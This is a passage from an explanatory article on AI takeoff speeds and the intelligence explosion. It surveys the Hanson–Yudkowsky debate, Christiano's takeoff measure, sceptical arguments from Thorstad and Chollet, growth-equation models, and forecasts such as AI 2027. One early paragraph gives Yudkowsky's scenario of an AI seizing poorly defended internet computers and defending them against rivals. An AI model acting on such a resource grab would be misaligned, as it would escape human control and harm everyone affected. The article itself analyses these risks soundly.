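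Yudkowsky thought the example lacked the essential ingredient, which he called "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Like the faster computers in Yudkowsky's Intel example, Engelbart's software helped the engineers without giving them better brains. He thought the rise of human brains, which gave one species control over all the others, was the better precedent.

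Hanson didn't see why an AI would gain more from its earlier successes than a team of people with good tools would. He listed conditions that make the winner of a contest pull far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky agreed that all of them mattered, but the two disagreed about which ones would hold for AI.

| Condition | If it favours one dominant project | If it favours many projects advancing together |
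|---|---|---|
| Design | Quality depends on a few crucial choices | Quality depends on many small choices |
| Information | Discoveries stay secret | Discoveries leak, and rivals copy them |
| Trade | The project can supply its own needs | Projects buy from one another, so suppliers share the gains |
| Earlier success | Each win makes the next one easier | Each win gives little lasting advantage |

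Hanson thought that information had become leakier over time. He noted that the earliest form of life seems to have eliminated all its rivals, whereas farming and industry spread widely and left their early adopters less dominant. Yudkowsky replied that an AI might seize resources and keep others from using them. For example, it could take over the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs.

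The main question is therefore how intelligence is put together. If it depends on a few deep insights, a small group could find the last one in private and gain an enormous lead. But no group could produce everything needed if intelligence depends on a vast collection of separate skills and facts, and each would do better by trading with the others. The two men had already disagreed about this in 1998, when Hanson contrasted Yudkowsky's "few big wins" with "lots of little insights". John Clark, another member of the list, had then asked what would happen if a billion small insights were needed but machines discovered them astronomically faster. In that case Hanson would be right about what intelligence consists of, but change could still be sudden.

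Engelbart's failure is a single case involving human designers, so it can't settle what would happen with machines. The rise of humans is also a single case, and it took far longer than any AI project would. The economist who reviewed the published debate for Econlib agreed with Hanson that change would be gradual and decentralised, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all.

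Later progress in AI did not clearly support either Yudkowsky's or Hanson's view. In a 2021 written discussion, Yudkowsky acknowledged that deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, had advanced much faster and earlier than the view he had defended against Hanson implied. He took this as a warning that reality can be more extreme than his arguments suggest. But the same progress came from several organisations using broadly similar methods, which is closer to what Hanson had described.

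### Christiano's slow takeoff

Hanson and Yudkowsky had no agreed measure of how sudden a takeoff would be. Christiano proposed one in a February 2018 blog post, "Takeoff Speeds". By his definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. This test depends only on the order of the two doublings, whereas Bostrom's categories are based on how long the transition to superintelligence takes.

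"Slow" is relative here. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 per cent a year, several times faster than the world economy grows now. If output doubled in eight years, then in four, then two, then one, it would grow sixteen-fold in 15 years. According to the figures in *Hyperbolic growth*, the sixteen-fold increase that ended in 1995 began in 1900. The takeoff would still count as slow even if the doubling times kept halving and output reached a finite-time singularity in year 16.

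Christiano expected a slow takeoff because weaker systems come before stronger ones. Before anyone builds AI powerful enough to double output in a year, he argued, someone will probably have built AI that can raise it by 50 per cent, and he expected the gap between the two to last years. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he therefore described the disagreement as one about the period before powerful AI. He thought weaker systems would already have transformed the world by then, while believers in a fast takeoff thought something would prevent this. On his view, a slow takeoff brings large effects sooner. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous in 2021, because people who expect a slow takeoff often also expect the large effects to be further away.

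The test is so demanding that Hanson's forecast could fail it. In his 2008 scenario, economic growth speeds up from its normal rate to a doubling of output every year within about three years. If growth accelerates smoothly, output would rise by only about half in the four years before the first one-year doubling. The change would then count as a fast takeoff, even though Hanson attributed it to thousands of small improvements.

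In the 2021 discussion, Christiano gave a fast takeoff in this sense a probability of about 30 per cent, and the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky imagined only 10 to 20 per cent. Some other participants objected to the measure. For a takeoff to count as slow, people must deploy weaker AI widely enough, and for long enough, to double the economy. That becomes unlikely if superintelligence is only a few years away, however smoothly the technology improves. The measure also gives no clear result if a catastrophe ends economic growth before output ever doubles in a year.

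Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made the more practical objection that AI could, and probably would, bring the world to a point of no return before economic growth accelerates. A government that waited for the four-year doubling as a warning might therefore act too late. Other forecasters prefer to measure takeoff by what AI systems can do, for example by the time between systems that triple the amount of research labour and systems that outperform the best human scientists at everything.

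The argument about goals that Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2025 would apply even if the world economy doubled over four years first.

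## The sceptical view: why capability may not run away

Max More and Robin Hanson objected to a sudden singularity, but not to the idea of superhuman minds. Other sceptics think self-improving machines would improve more slowly long before they far surpassed humans. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that "general intelligence" is a clear idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He denies that their intelligence would then grow faster and faster until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours.

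### How much growth an explosion needs

Thorstad first works out how fast this growth would have to be. If machine intelligence grew by 2 per cent a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years. Most writers on the intelligence explosion have faster growth in mind. In one of Bostrom's examples, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and becomes infinite after eighteen months.

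Fast growth would also have to last, and Thorstad uses world population to show how easily it can stop. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a well-known model from 1960, it would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

He therefore puts the burden of proof on proponents. He calls their claim extraordinary, meaning that it has a low probability before we consider the specific evidence for it. They need strong evidence that explosive growth will happen, not just that it is physically possible. Until they supply that evidence, we should think explosive growth unlikely, even if nobody can refute the claim.

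How low that starting probability should be depends on what we compare an explosion with. Few technologies have grown like Bostrom's example. But in Hanson's history of the world economy, growth twice sped up more than a hundredfold, so someone who starts from that record will find another jump less surprising. Thorstad's demand also applies most strongly to the fastest scenarios. Chalmers allowed decades for the step to superintelligence, and a doubling every two years would fit his timetable.

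Thorstad finds Chalmers's and Bostrom's evidence insufficient. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He also argues that the comparison confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but unable to design a computer.

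To support his assumption that recalcitrance falls as machines improve, Bostrom appealed to Moore's law, supposing that the capacity of computers had doubled every eighteen months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that the effort was not constant, because the chip industry put far more research into later doublings than into earlier ones. This is Thorstad's most damaging point against Bostrom, since it removes the historical support for the version of the model in which intelligence grows to infinity.

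Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the abstract of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the working paper behind the article. In the published abstract he used "undersupported" instead, which fits these criticisms better because a gap in Bostrom's evidence doesn't show that growth will be slow. His case for slow growth relies on his arguments about research, bottlenecks and physical limits.

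### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. Hanson made the same objection in 1998, but Thorstad supports it with figures. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

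The best-known figures concern computer chips. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that the productivity of chip research falls by about 6.8 per cent a year, halving roughly every ten years. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews this work and other studies, and finds that improvements have required more and more research in many fields.

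Chips kept improving because companies kept adding researchers. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, an industry that had never added any would have slowed from doubling chip density every two years to doubling it about every 36 years.

A commentary, Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings a chip is about 32 million times as dense as at the start, so the next doubling adds vastly more than the first one did. The commentator finds it unsurprising that this takes more people. (He gives the increase in researchers as 25-fold, where Bloom and colleagues have 18.)

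The figures that Thorstad cites against an explosion would allow one if machines did all the research on chips and got twice as much done whenever chips became twice as dense. Thorstad dates the 18-fold rise in effort to the years from 1971 to 2014, which is about 21 doublings in density at one every two years. Each doubling therefore took only about 14 per cent more effort than the one before. The machines' output would double each time, so it would grow much faster than the difficulty of the work, as Yudkowsky's series of ever shorter doublings requires.

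These assumptions are generous, though. Machines would have to run the experiments and build the factories as well as do the thinking. A chip with twice as many transistors would have to yield twice as much research. The difficulty of improving chips would also have to rise no faster than before, although transistors are now approaching the size of atoms.

Thorstad argues that machines can't escape the problem, because the difficulty lies in the ideas and not in the researchers. He adds that even small increases in difficulty add up to a very large one over many rounds of improvement. Both points are correct, but the research workforce could also multiply over those rounds. Data from Bloom and colleagues show that a fixed amount of effort would bring slower and slower progress. Like Hanson's examples, these data come from human research, so they don't show how quickly the effort would grow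 if machines supplied it.

### Bottlenecks, physical limits and slow returns

Thorstad applies the bottleneck argument about Vinge's fast thinkers to hardware as well. Better computers require mines, factories, specialised equipment and a lot of energy, and he thinks it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Physics also limits chips, since the transistors in the best ones are only about ten times as wide as an atom and circuits overheat if too much power goes through them. In addition, a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

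Yudkowsky had answered similar points seven years earlier in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He agreed that growth must stop somewhere, since even the most intelligent mind would run out of atoms. But he argued that the limit may be too high to protect us, just as a supernova isn't infinitely hot but you still can't survive one in a fireproof suit. He also accepted that bottlenecks would slow progress. If AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, he guessed, waiting for experiments and computers might hold their progress to fifty times the normal rate.

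Fifty is only a guess, but it illustrates how researchers could do fifty years' work in one even with bottlenecks. Yudkowsky's reply therefore weakens Thorstad's case on bottlenecks and physical limits. It doesn't provide the positive evidence Thorstad demands, because showing that an obstacle might not stop an explosion gives no reason to expect one.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best chips grew from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found the same linear progress in Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling as in computer chess.

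However, whether the line is straight depends on the scale. In the Elo system used to rate chess and Go players, a 400-point lead gives a player odds of about ten to one, and an 800-point lead gives about a hundred to one. A program whose rating rises steadily is therefore multiplying its odds against any fixed opponent. To know whether returns are slow, we would have to know which scale matches the ability to improve AI.

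In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) sees diminishing returns in AI itself, but his evidence has a similar problem. By his figures, yearly spending on research and development grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while the best systems' yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. Because MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit, even if the systems are improving as fast as ever.

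### Chollet's argument from science

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, disputes the argument's view of intelligence. In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", he rejected the idea of a "brain in jar" that can become arbitrarily intelligent on its own. He later said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that intelligence comes from a brain, a body and an environment working together. If only the brain improves, another part of the system becomes the limit. Einstein might have remained a patent clerk if he hadn't met the right problem at the right time.

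The essay gives several examples. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human abilities. People with extremely high IQs seldom solve great scientific problems and don't take over the world. Chollet concluded that it takes a whole civilisation to create superhuman AI, and that no single AI could then build one better than itself.

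Yudkowsky replied that the same reasoning would wrongly imply that humans could not far surpass chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on their bodies and surroundings, yet humans, with their larger brains, went to the Moon. He thought that the differences between people were weak evidence about much greater intelligence, because all human brains have nearly the same design. He gave AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample to the claim about civilisation. The program started with no human games and surpassed centuries of human skill at Go after playing against itself for three days.

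Go is an unusually favourable case. A program can simulate millions of games exactly and learn at once who won, whereas a researcher may wait months to find out whether an idea works. AlphaGo Zero disproves the general rule that one system can't outdo a civilisation's accumulated work, but it doesn't show that a system could do the same in research.

Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no method beats random guessing on average over all possible problems. Yudkowsky pointed out that most of those problems have no pattern at all, while the real world is full of patterns. One method can therefore be much more general than another without being good at everything. For example, a rule that learns from earlier tosses suits any biased coin, whereas a rule that always gives a 73 per cent chance of heads suits only one kind. A person can also notice a repeating sequence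 such as heads, tails, tails.

Chollet's argument from science is harder to dismiss. Science has long improved itself by producing computers and instruments that speed up research. If self-improvement led to explosions, he argues, we should see one in science. Instead, science uses exponentially more people and money to make progress at a roughly constant rate. He cites work by Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the importance of discoveries made over more than a century and found no upward trend. Chollet blames what he calls exponential friction: researchers have more to learn before they can contribute, coordination takes more of their time, and the easy experiments have already been done.

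Yudkowsky broadly accepted this description of recent science, but he blamed human bureaucracy and brains. Every new scientist has to spend years learning what others already know, whereas a programmer can copy a trained AI system in moments. Copying would remove that delay, but it wouldn't make the remaining experiments cheaper.

Chollet also weakens his own analogy by suggesting that spending on science adjusts to keep progress linear, because people expect linear progress. If he is right, progress has been steady partly because of how much societies chose to invest, and they might choose differently if machine researchers were cheap.

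Chollet has since worked on measuring how well machines adapt. In a 2025 comment reposted by the programmer Simon Willison, he described his ARC-AGI-1 puzzles as the most basic test of fluid intelligence and said that a system that failed it had almost no ability to handle unfamiliar situations. A system might have that ability and still be unable to speed up AI research, so the test can't settle the 2017 argument.

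### Does an explosion need a single scale?

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang says in *Why computers won't make themselves smarter* that proponents of an intelligence explosion assume a single number can usefully represent intelligence, as IQ is supposed to. Chollet calls intelligence "very multidimensional" and objects even to the phrase "human-level", because it implies a ladder with humans on one of the rungs.

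This is a good objection to claims that a machine will be a thousand times more intelligent than a person, which mean little without a unit of intelligence. But an intelligence explosion doesn't require such a unit. If each AI system needed less time than its predecessor to halve the cost of training a model of a given quality, AI research would be speeding up, however we defined intelligence. Thorstad acknowledges that proponents may be able to restate their case this way, and Chalmers had already said that his argument would work with another term in place of "intelligence".

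The restated argument supports a narrower conclusion, however. If intelligence is one quantity, a machine that gains more of it improves at everything. But if it is many separate abilities, proponents also have to show that progress in AI research would make machines better at medicine or diplomacy. Otherwise, an intelligence explosion could produce systems that are exceptionally good at designing AI but ordinary at most other things.

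AI research requires a mixture of skills. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected the former to be harder to automate. If machines ran experiments a hundred times faster but people still had to decide which ones were worth running, the speed of those decisions would limit progress.

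Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed the possibility of AI systems improving themselves recursively. Technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews, so doubts like Thorstad's were much more common than outright rejection. The group was small and not a random sample (157 other people had declined or not replied), so we can't assume the same proportions hold among AI researchers in general.

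### Religion in technical dress

Chollet told the podcast that for many people the singularity is a "belief system" and part of their identity. He thought it appealed to them because it follows the plot of many religious myths, in which a final event destroys the world and a new order replaces it. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, developed the comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), where he found the hopes of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing in the work of Moravec and Kurzweil. El Louadi makes a political version of the charge, arguing that fear of superintelligence distracts the public from the power a few companies already have.

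In his 1998 comment on Vinge, the science-fiction writer David Brin placed the singularity in a tradition he called "techno-transcendentalism", the hope of reaching a higher state of existence through knowledge and skill. His earlier examples included Marxists, Freudians, eugenicists and the enthusiasts of the 1950s who promised nuclear energy too cheap to meter. He wrote that such people often felt a kind of contempt for the society around them.

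Yet Brin considered a singularity highly likely. He thought that as weapons of mass destruction spread, humanity would need a rapid increase in wisdom to survive, and that the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". This gives a reason to want a singularity but doesn't show that one is likely, and it is the kind of thinking he had warned about.

In his reply to Yudkowsky's comment, Vinge said that he felt great emotional sympathy with it and that this ought to make him very careful. He noticed that Yudkowsky presented the singularity as both good and practically inevitable, a combination that had driven many successful ideologies whether or not they were true. "But ... sometimes the combo assertion is true!" he added. He advised watching what happened and comparing it with the scenarios people had imagined.

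Vinge was right that the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. People dreamed of flying for thousands of years, and the myth of Icarus was not evidence that the Wright brothers would fail. Still, the religious comparison is a reason not to treat believers' conviction as evidence, since they might feel just as certain if they were wrong.

The same caution applies to sceptics. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others pointed out that AI companies have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do because they depend on investors.

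## How takeoff models turn the singularity into equations

Thorstad stresses that ideas get harder to find, while Yudkowsky emphasizes that machine researchers could multiply and speed up. Both could be right. If so, the outcome depends on which effect is larger, and economists and AI forecasters have tried to work this out by putting both effects into one equation.

### The growth equation

Many of their models reduce to

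dA/dt = kA^p

where A measures AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it grows, and k sets the pace. The feedback exponent, p, describes how strongly capability feeds its own growth. If A doubles, its speed of growth also doubles when p is 1, quadruples when p is 2, and rises by only about 41 per cent when p is 0.5.

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.693 a year, which makes A double every year when p is 1.

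| Years elapsed | A when p = 0.5 | A when p = 1 | A when p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4 | 10.6 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 56 |
| 2.8 | 3.9 | 7.0 | about 1,100 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 16 | none, since A became infinite after about 2.9 years |

To find the date in the last column, we add up the time that each small gain in A takes. For any p other than 1, the sum is

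kt = (1 − A^(1−p)) / (p − 1)

If p is above 1, A^(1−p) shrinks towards zero as A grows, so the right-hand side never exceeds 1/(p − 1). All the growth, however large, then fits into a period of

t* = 1 / (k(p − 1))

With p at 1.5, this is 1/(0.693 × 0.5), or about 2.9 years. If p is below 1, A^(1−p) grows without limit as A increases, and so does the time needed, so A never becomes infinite at a finite date.

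Doubling k halves all of these times without changing the shape of the curve. Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, so only p determines whether the doublings speed up. At p = 1.5, each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the previous one.

### Where the exponent comes from

The economist Charles Jones proposed a model of research in 1995 that now supplies p in many of these models. Its central equation, as Ord writes it, is

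dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate falls by about a quarter each time A doubles.

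With a fixed number of people, p is therefore 1 − β, and growth is slower than exponential. Jones attributed past steady growth to the rising number of researchers. The chip industry also kept up its doublings by adding researchers.

AI could make the number of researchers depend on A. Suppose an AI system already does AI research as well as a person, and let A be its efficiency, meaning how much research it does with a given amount of computing power, or compute. The total supply of AI labour is then compute times efficiency, L = CA, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives

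dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With compute fixed, p = 1 + λ − β, so p exceeds 1 when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when the returns ratio, r = λ/β, exceeds 1. This ratio is the number of times efficiency eventually doubles when research effort doubles once. If r is above 1, each doubling of the AI workforce leads to more than one further doubling.

r and p have the same threshold, but two cases with the same r can have different values of p. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5 and p is 1.2. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, r is still 1.5 but p is only 1.1. With k at 0.693, the model reaches infinity after about 7 years in the first case and about 14 in the second.

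This is easy to get wrong because Ord writes r for the exponent called p here, while other authors use r for the ratio. An r of 1.5 in Ord's sense would give the 2.9 years in the table. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) write the condition with a sum instead of the ratio, φ + λ > 1, where φ is 1 − β.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

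Ord's main objection to these models, in the paper he published in August 2026, is that raising A to a power is a convenient assumption. Within the equation dA/dt = kA^p, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Other equations behave differently. One of them is

dA/dt = kA log A

If A starts at 2 and k is again 0.693, the logarithm of A doubles every year. A is then 4 after one year, 16 after two, 256 after three, 65,536 after four and over four billion after five. A eventually overtakes every exponential, but it is finite at every date.

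Ord considers the equation plausible if A is the number of AI researchers and each one, by benefiting slightly from the others' work, contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, Kurzweil had preferred this form for a similar reason, and he also found it hard to explain how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. Ord admits that the case is narrow, because a little duplicated work or extra difficulty would change the kind of growth.

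The case becomes much broader when a model gives each round of self-improvement a generation time. The equations above treat feedback as continuous, so every gain immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, developers have to finish an improvement before it can help with another. With k = 1 and p = 2, a continuous model that starts at 1 reaches infinity after one year. If each round instead takes a year and adds A² to A, the values at the end of the first five years are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442.

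Ord proves that a model with separate rounds has a finite-time singularity only if it meets two conditions. The rounds must shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period, and A must grow without limit over those rounds. Yudkowsky's halving intervals meet the first condition. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on fail it because their total length grows without limit, even though each round is shorter than the last. A model with these rounds has no finite-time singularity, however much A grows in each one.

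He illustrates the point with two processes. In the first, round n lasts 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, round n lasts 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second process has a singularity. But if A starts at 1 in both, it has 620 digits after about two years of the first process and is only about 70 after fifty years of the second. A model with a singularity can therefore grow far more slowly for decades than a model without one.

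Ord sees risks even without a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. He warns that the technology might then advance faster than safety research and society's ability to respond, and that a lead of a few months over a rival would become a much larger gap in capability.

Ord's result also limits what anyone could learn from watching an explosion begin. If capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but the pattern could continue forever without capability reaching infinity. Ord treats a measured exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, because the outcome depends on what happens at levels of A that nobody has observed. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

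### Efficiency is not intelligence

Because A stands for efficiency in the economists' models, Ord says they describe an "efficiency explosion", or more exactly an explosion in the supply of labour. The number of AI researchers grows without any of them becoming more able. In Vinge's terms, this is at most weak superhumanity. Ord thinks the result may still be a useful lower bound, since an AI workforce could also work on making itself more intelligent, and presumably would when that helped more than improving efficiency.

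Treating AI labour as a single quantity also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) rejects this assumption because it implies that some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper instead separates efficiency from capability, which it defines as the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform. Greater efficiency adds labour only to the tasks AI can already do, so people keep doing the rest until AI becomes capable of taking them over.

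That distinction answers the objection that many poor researchers do not equal one good one. But capability in this sense stops at 100 per cent, which a system would reach by performing every research task as well as the best human, so the measure cannot represent Vinge's strong superhumanity.

Ord raises a related problem, which is that a measure can become infinite without the system becoming infinitely capable. If a system stops making mistakes, for example, the time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but its reliability has only reached 100 per cent. He compares this with the edge of a black hole, where an early description gave infinite values that physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates. He thinks the same could happen with the "time horizon", a popular measure of AI progress based on how long a person would take to do the tasks that a system can complete. A system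 with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks of the kind in the test, but it might still be poor at learning from few examples or at creative work.

### How an explosion would end

In his closing section, Ord considers what would stop an explosion. He thinks it could stop well short of the limits of intelligence itself, although writers often assume that it would reach them and describe the result as nearly omniscient. The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows, and the best possible neural network far below the best possible program. Training data may lack information on many subjects, especially knowledge that people don't put into words. The AI that starts the process may also have weaknesses that its successors inherit. Different explosions could therefore end at different levels.

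The speed of growth may have a limit too. Ord thinks each kind of improvement round probably has some minimum duration. A system can redesign its "scaffold", the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, within seconds, but better training methods take months, and developing a successor to the light-based machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The shortest rounds affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good, so he expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else improves.

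If so, and if each round multiplies A by a constant factor, he expects four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens each round, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds approach their minimum length. Growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate.
4. Capability nears a ceiling, and growth slows to a stop.

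An equation with a finite-time singularity could fit the second phase well and fail in the third, which is the kind of breakdown Vinge had in mind. The curve also contains the "inflexion point" that defined the singularity in the Extropians' list of questions, because progress is fastest shortly before the ceiling begins to slow it. Forecasts of runaway change and forecasts of a slowdown can therefore describe successive parts of one curve.

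### Several feedback loops at once

The equation for efficiency contains one feedback loop, in which better software does more research on software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in each sector makes research in the others more productive. It also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes faster than exponential if the loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

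Two sectors can sustain growth together that neither would sustain alone. Suppose every 1 per cent gain in software leads to further gains of 0.6 per cent in software and 0.5 per cent in chips, and every 1 per cent gain in chips leads to further gains of 0.6 per cent in chips and 0.5 per cent in software. With software alone, each round of gains would be smaller than the last, and the total would approach only 2.5 per cent (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + ...). With both sectors, each 1 per cent gain leads to 1.1 per cent of further gains across the two, so the gains get larger each round.

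In the simulation by Davidson and his co-authors, a singularity occurs within six years if machines do all software research and 5 per cent of the research tasks in other sectors. They set the simulation's parameters to match trends in AI progress. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent this result if machines take over further tasks quickly enough.

The simulation assumes that software research is completely automated, so the six years aren't a forecast for today's economy. A sceptic who doubts that machines will ever do all of this work could accept the model without expecting a singularity. Ord's point about generation time also applies, so the simulated growth might be extremely fast but finite. The 5 per cent assumption is perhaps more surprising, since it means that most research outside software could still be done by humans.

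*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies similar reasoning to competing developers. It uses the ratio of the strength of the feedback to the rate at which research gets harder. If this ratio is below 1, gains die out over successive rounds, as in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction. If developers share their improvements, the ratio can be above 1 for the field as a whole even when it is below 1 for each developer alone. Hanson had treated leaking discoveries as a reason to doubt that one project could outrun the world. In this model, such leaks can cause an explosion in which no project gets far ahead.

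### When compute is the bottleneck

A software explosion has to run on the computers that exist when it starts. Researchers use compute to test their ideas, so a larger AI workforce may have to wait for compute to run its experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists compute and training data as two things that could slow software progress.

Whitfill and Wu include this by making research effort depend on both labour and compute. Their elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace compute. If σ is above 1, more careful thought about which experiments to run can make up for running fewer of them. If σ is below 1, researchers eventually need more compute to make use of more labour. When σ is 1, another parameter, γ, gives the weight of compute. The last column of the table uses λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and γ = 0.5.

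| Can labour replace compute? | Long-run value of p with compute fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Easily (σ above 1) | 1 + λ − β | 1.2 |
| Partly (σ equal to 1) | 1 + (1 − γ)λ − β | 0.9 |
| Poorly (σ below 1) | 1 − β | 0.6 |

When σ is below 1, the AI workforce drops out of the exponent, and p is the same as for a fixed number of human researchers. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as technology improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Using data from four AI companies, they estimate that σ is well above 1 under one set of assumptions and near zero under another.

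However, these results are for the very long run. If labour and compute start with equal weight, unlimited labour can at most double research effort when σ is 0.5, but can multiply it by up to 512 when σ is 0.9. Neither case leads to a singularity, but the bottleneck in the second could still allow years of very rapid progress.

### Forethought's three loops

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, separates the feedback into three loops. In the software loop, AI improves its own algorithms and data. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips, and in the chip production loop, it helps build more factories and chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* defines a software intelligence explosion as accelerating progress from software alone, and tests for one by assuming that hardware stays constant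 once AI systems can fully automate AI research.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates how likely each loop is to keep progress accelerating on its own. It gives about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. Overall acceleration is even more likely, because all three loops can contribute.

Chip production, the loop with the best odds, is probably also the slowest. It should suffer least from ideas getting harder to find, because another factory of the same design needs no new ideas, but a factory takes years to build. A new algorithm can be used almost at once, though each one may be harder to find than the last. If the software loop failed and the others succeeded, AI could still transform the world, but people would have much longer to see it coming. The estimates are judgements about whether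 progress would accelerate, so even a correct 80 per cent would not make a takeoff within months likely.

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, points out that some people call any feedback from AI to AI research "recursive self-improvement", while others reserve the phrase for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Two forecasters can therefore agree on the numbers and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

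### The AI 2027 forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario published in April 2025 by a group of forecasters, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who had objected to using economic growth as the measure of takeoff. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) explains how the group timed the scenario's takeoff. The forecast starts with an AI system that can do any coding task as well as an AI company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply, and ends with one that is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. It assumes that the first system exists in March 2027 and that training compute does not increase after that.

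For each stage, they then estimate how long people would need to complete it without help from AI and how many times faster AI makes software progress. A simulation combines the two estimates, gradually raising the speed-up as each stage proceeds.

| Stage | Time needed by people alone (median) | Speed-up at the start and end of the stage | Median date of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| From superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | 5 to 25 times | July 2027 |
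| From there to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | November 2027 |
| From there to superintelligence in every field | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | April 2028 |

The resulting takeoff compresses more than a century of human research into about one year, which would be moderate on Bostrom's scale. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect coding itself to become about a hundred times as fast, but the first speed-up is only fivefold because researchers would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results.

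The forecast makes the same comparison between rising ability and rising difficulty, though it doesn't use p. Each stage takes people about five times as long as the one before, while the initial speed-up grows first fivefold and then tenfold. If we simply divide the human time by the speed-up at the start of each stage, the stages take about 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4 years. If the speed-up had only tripled each time, to 15 and then 45, they would take 0.8, 1.3 and 2.1 years. The takeoff would then slow down, and the total would rise from about two years to more than four.

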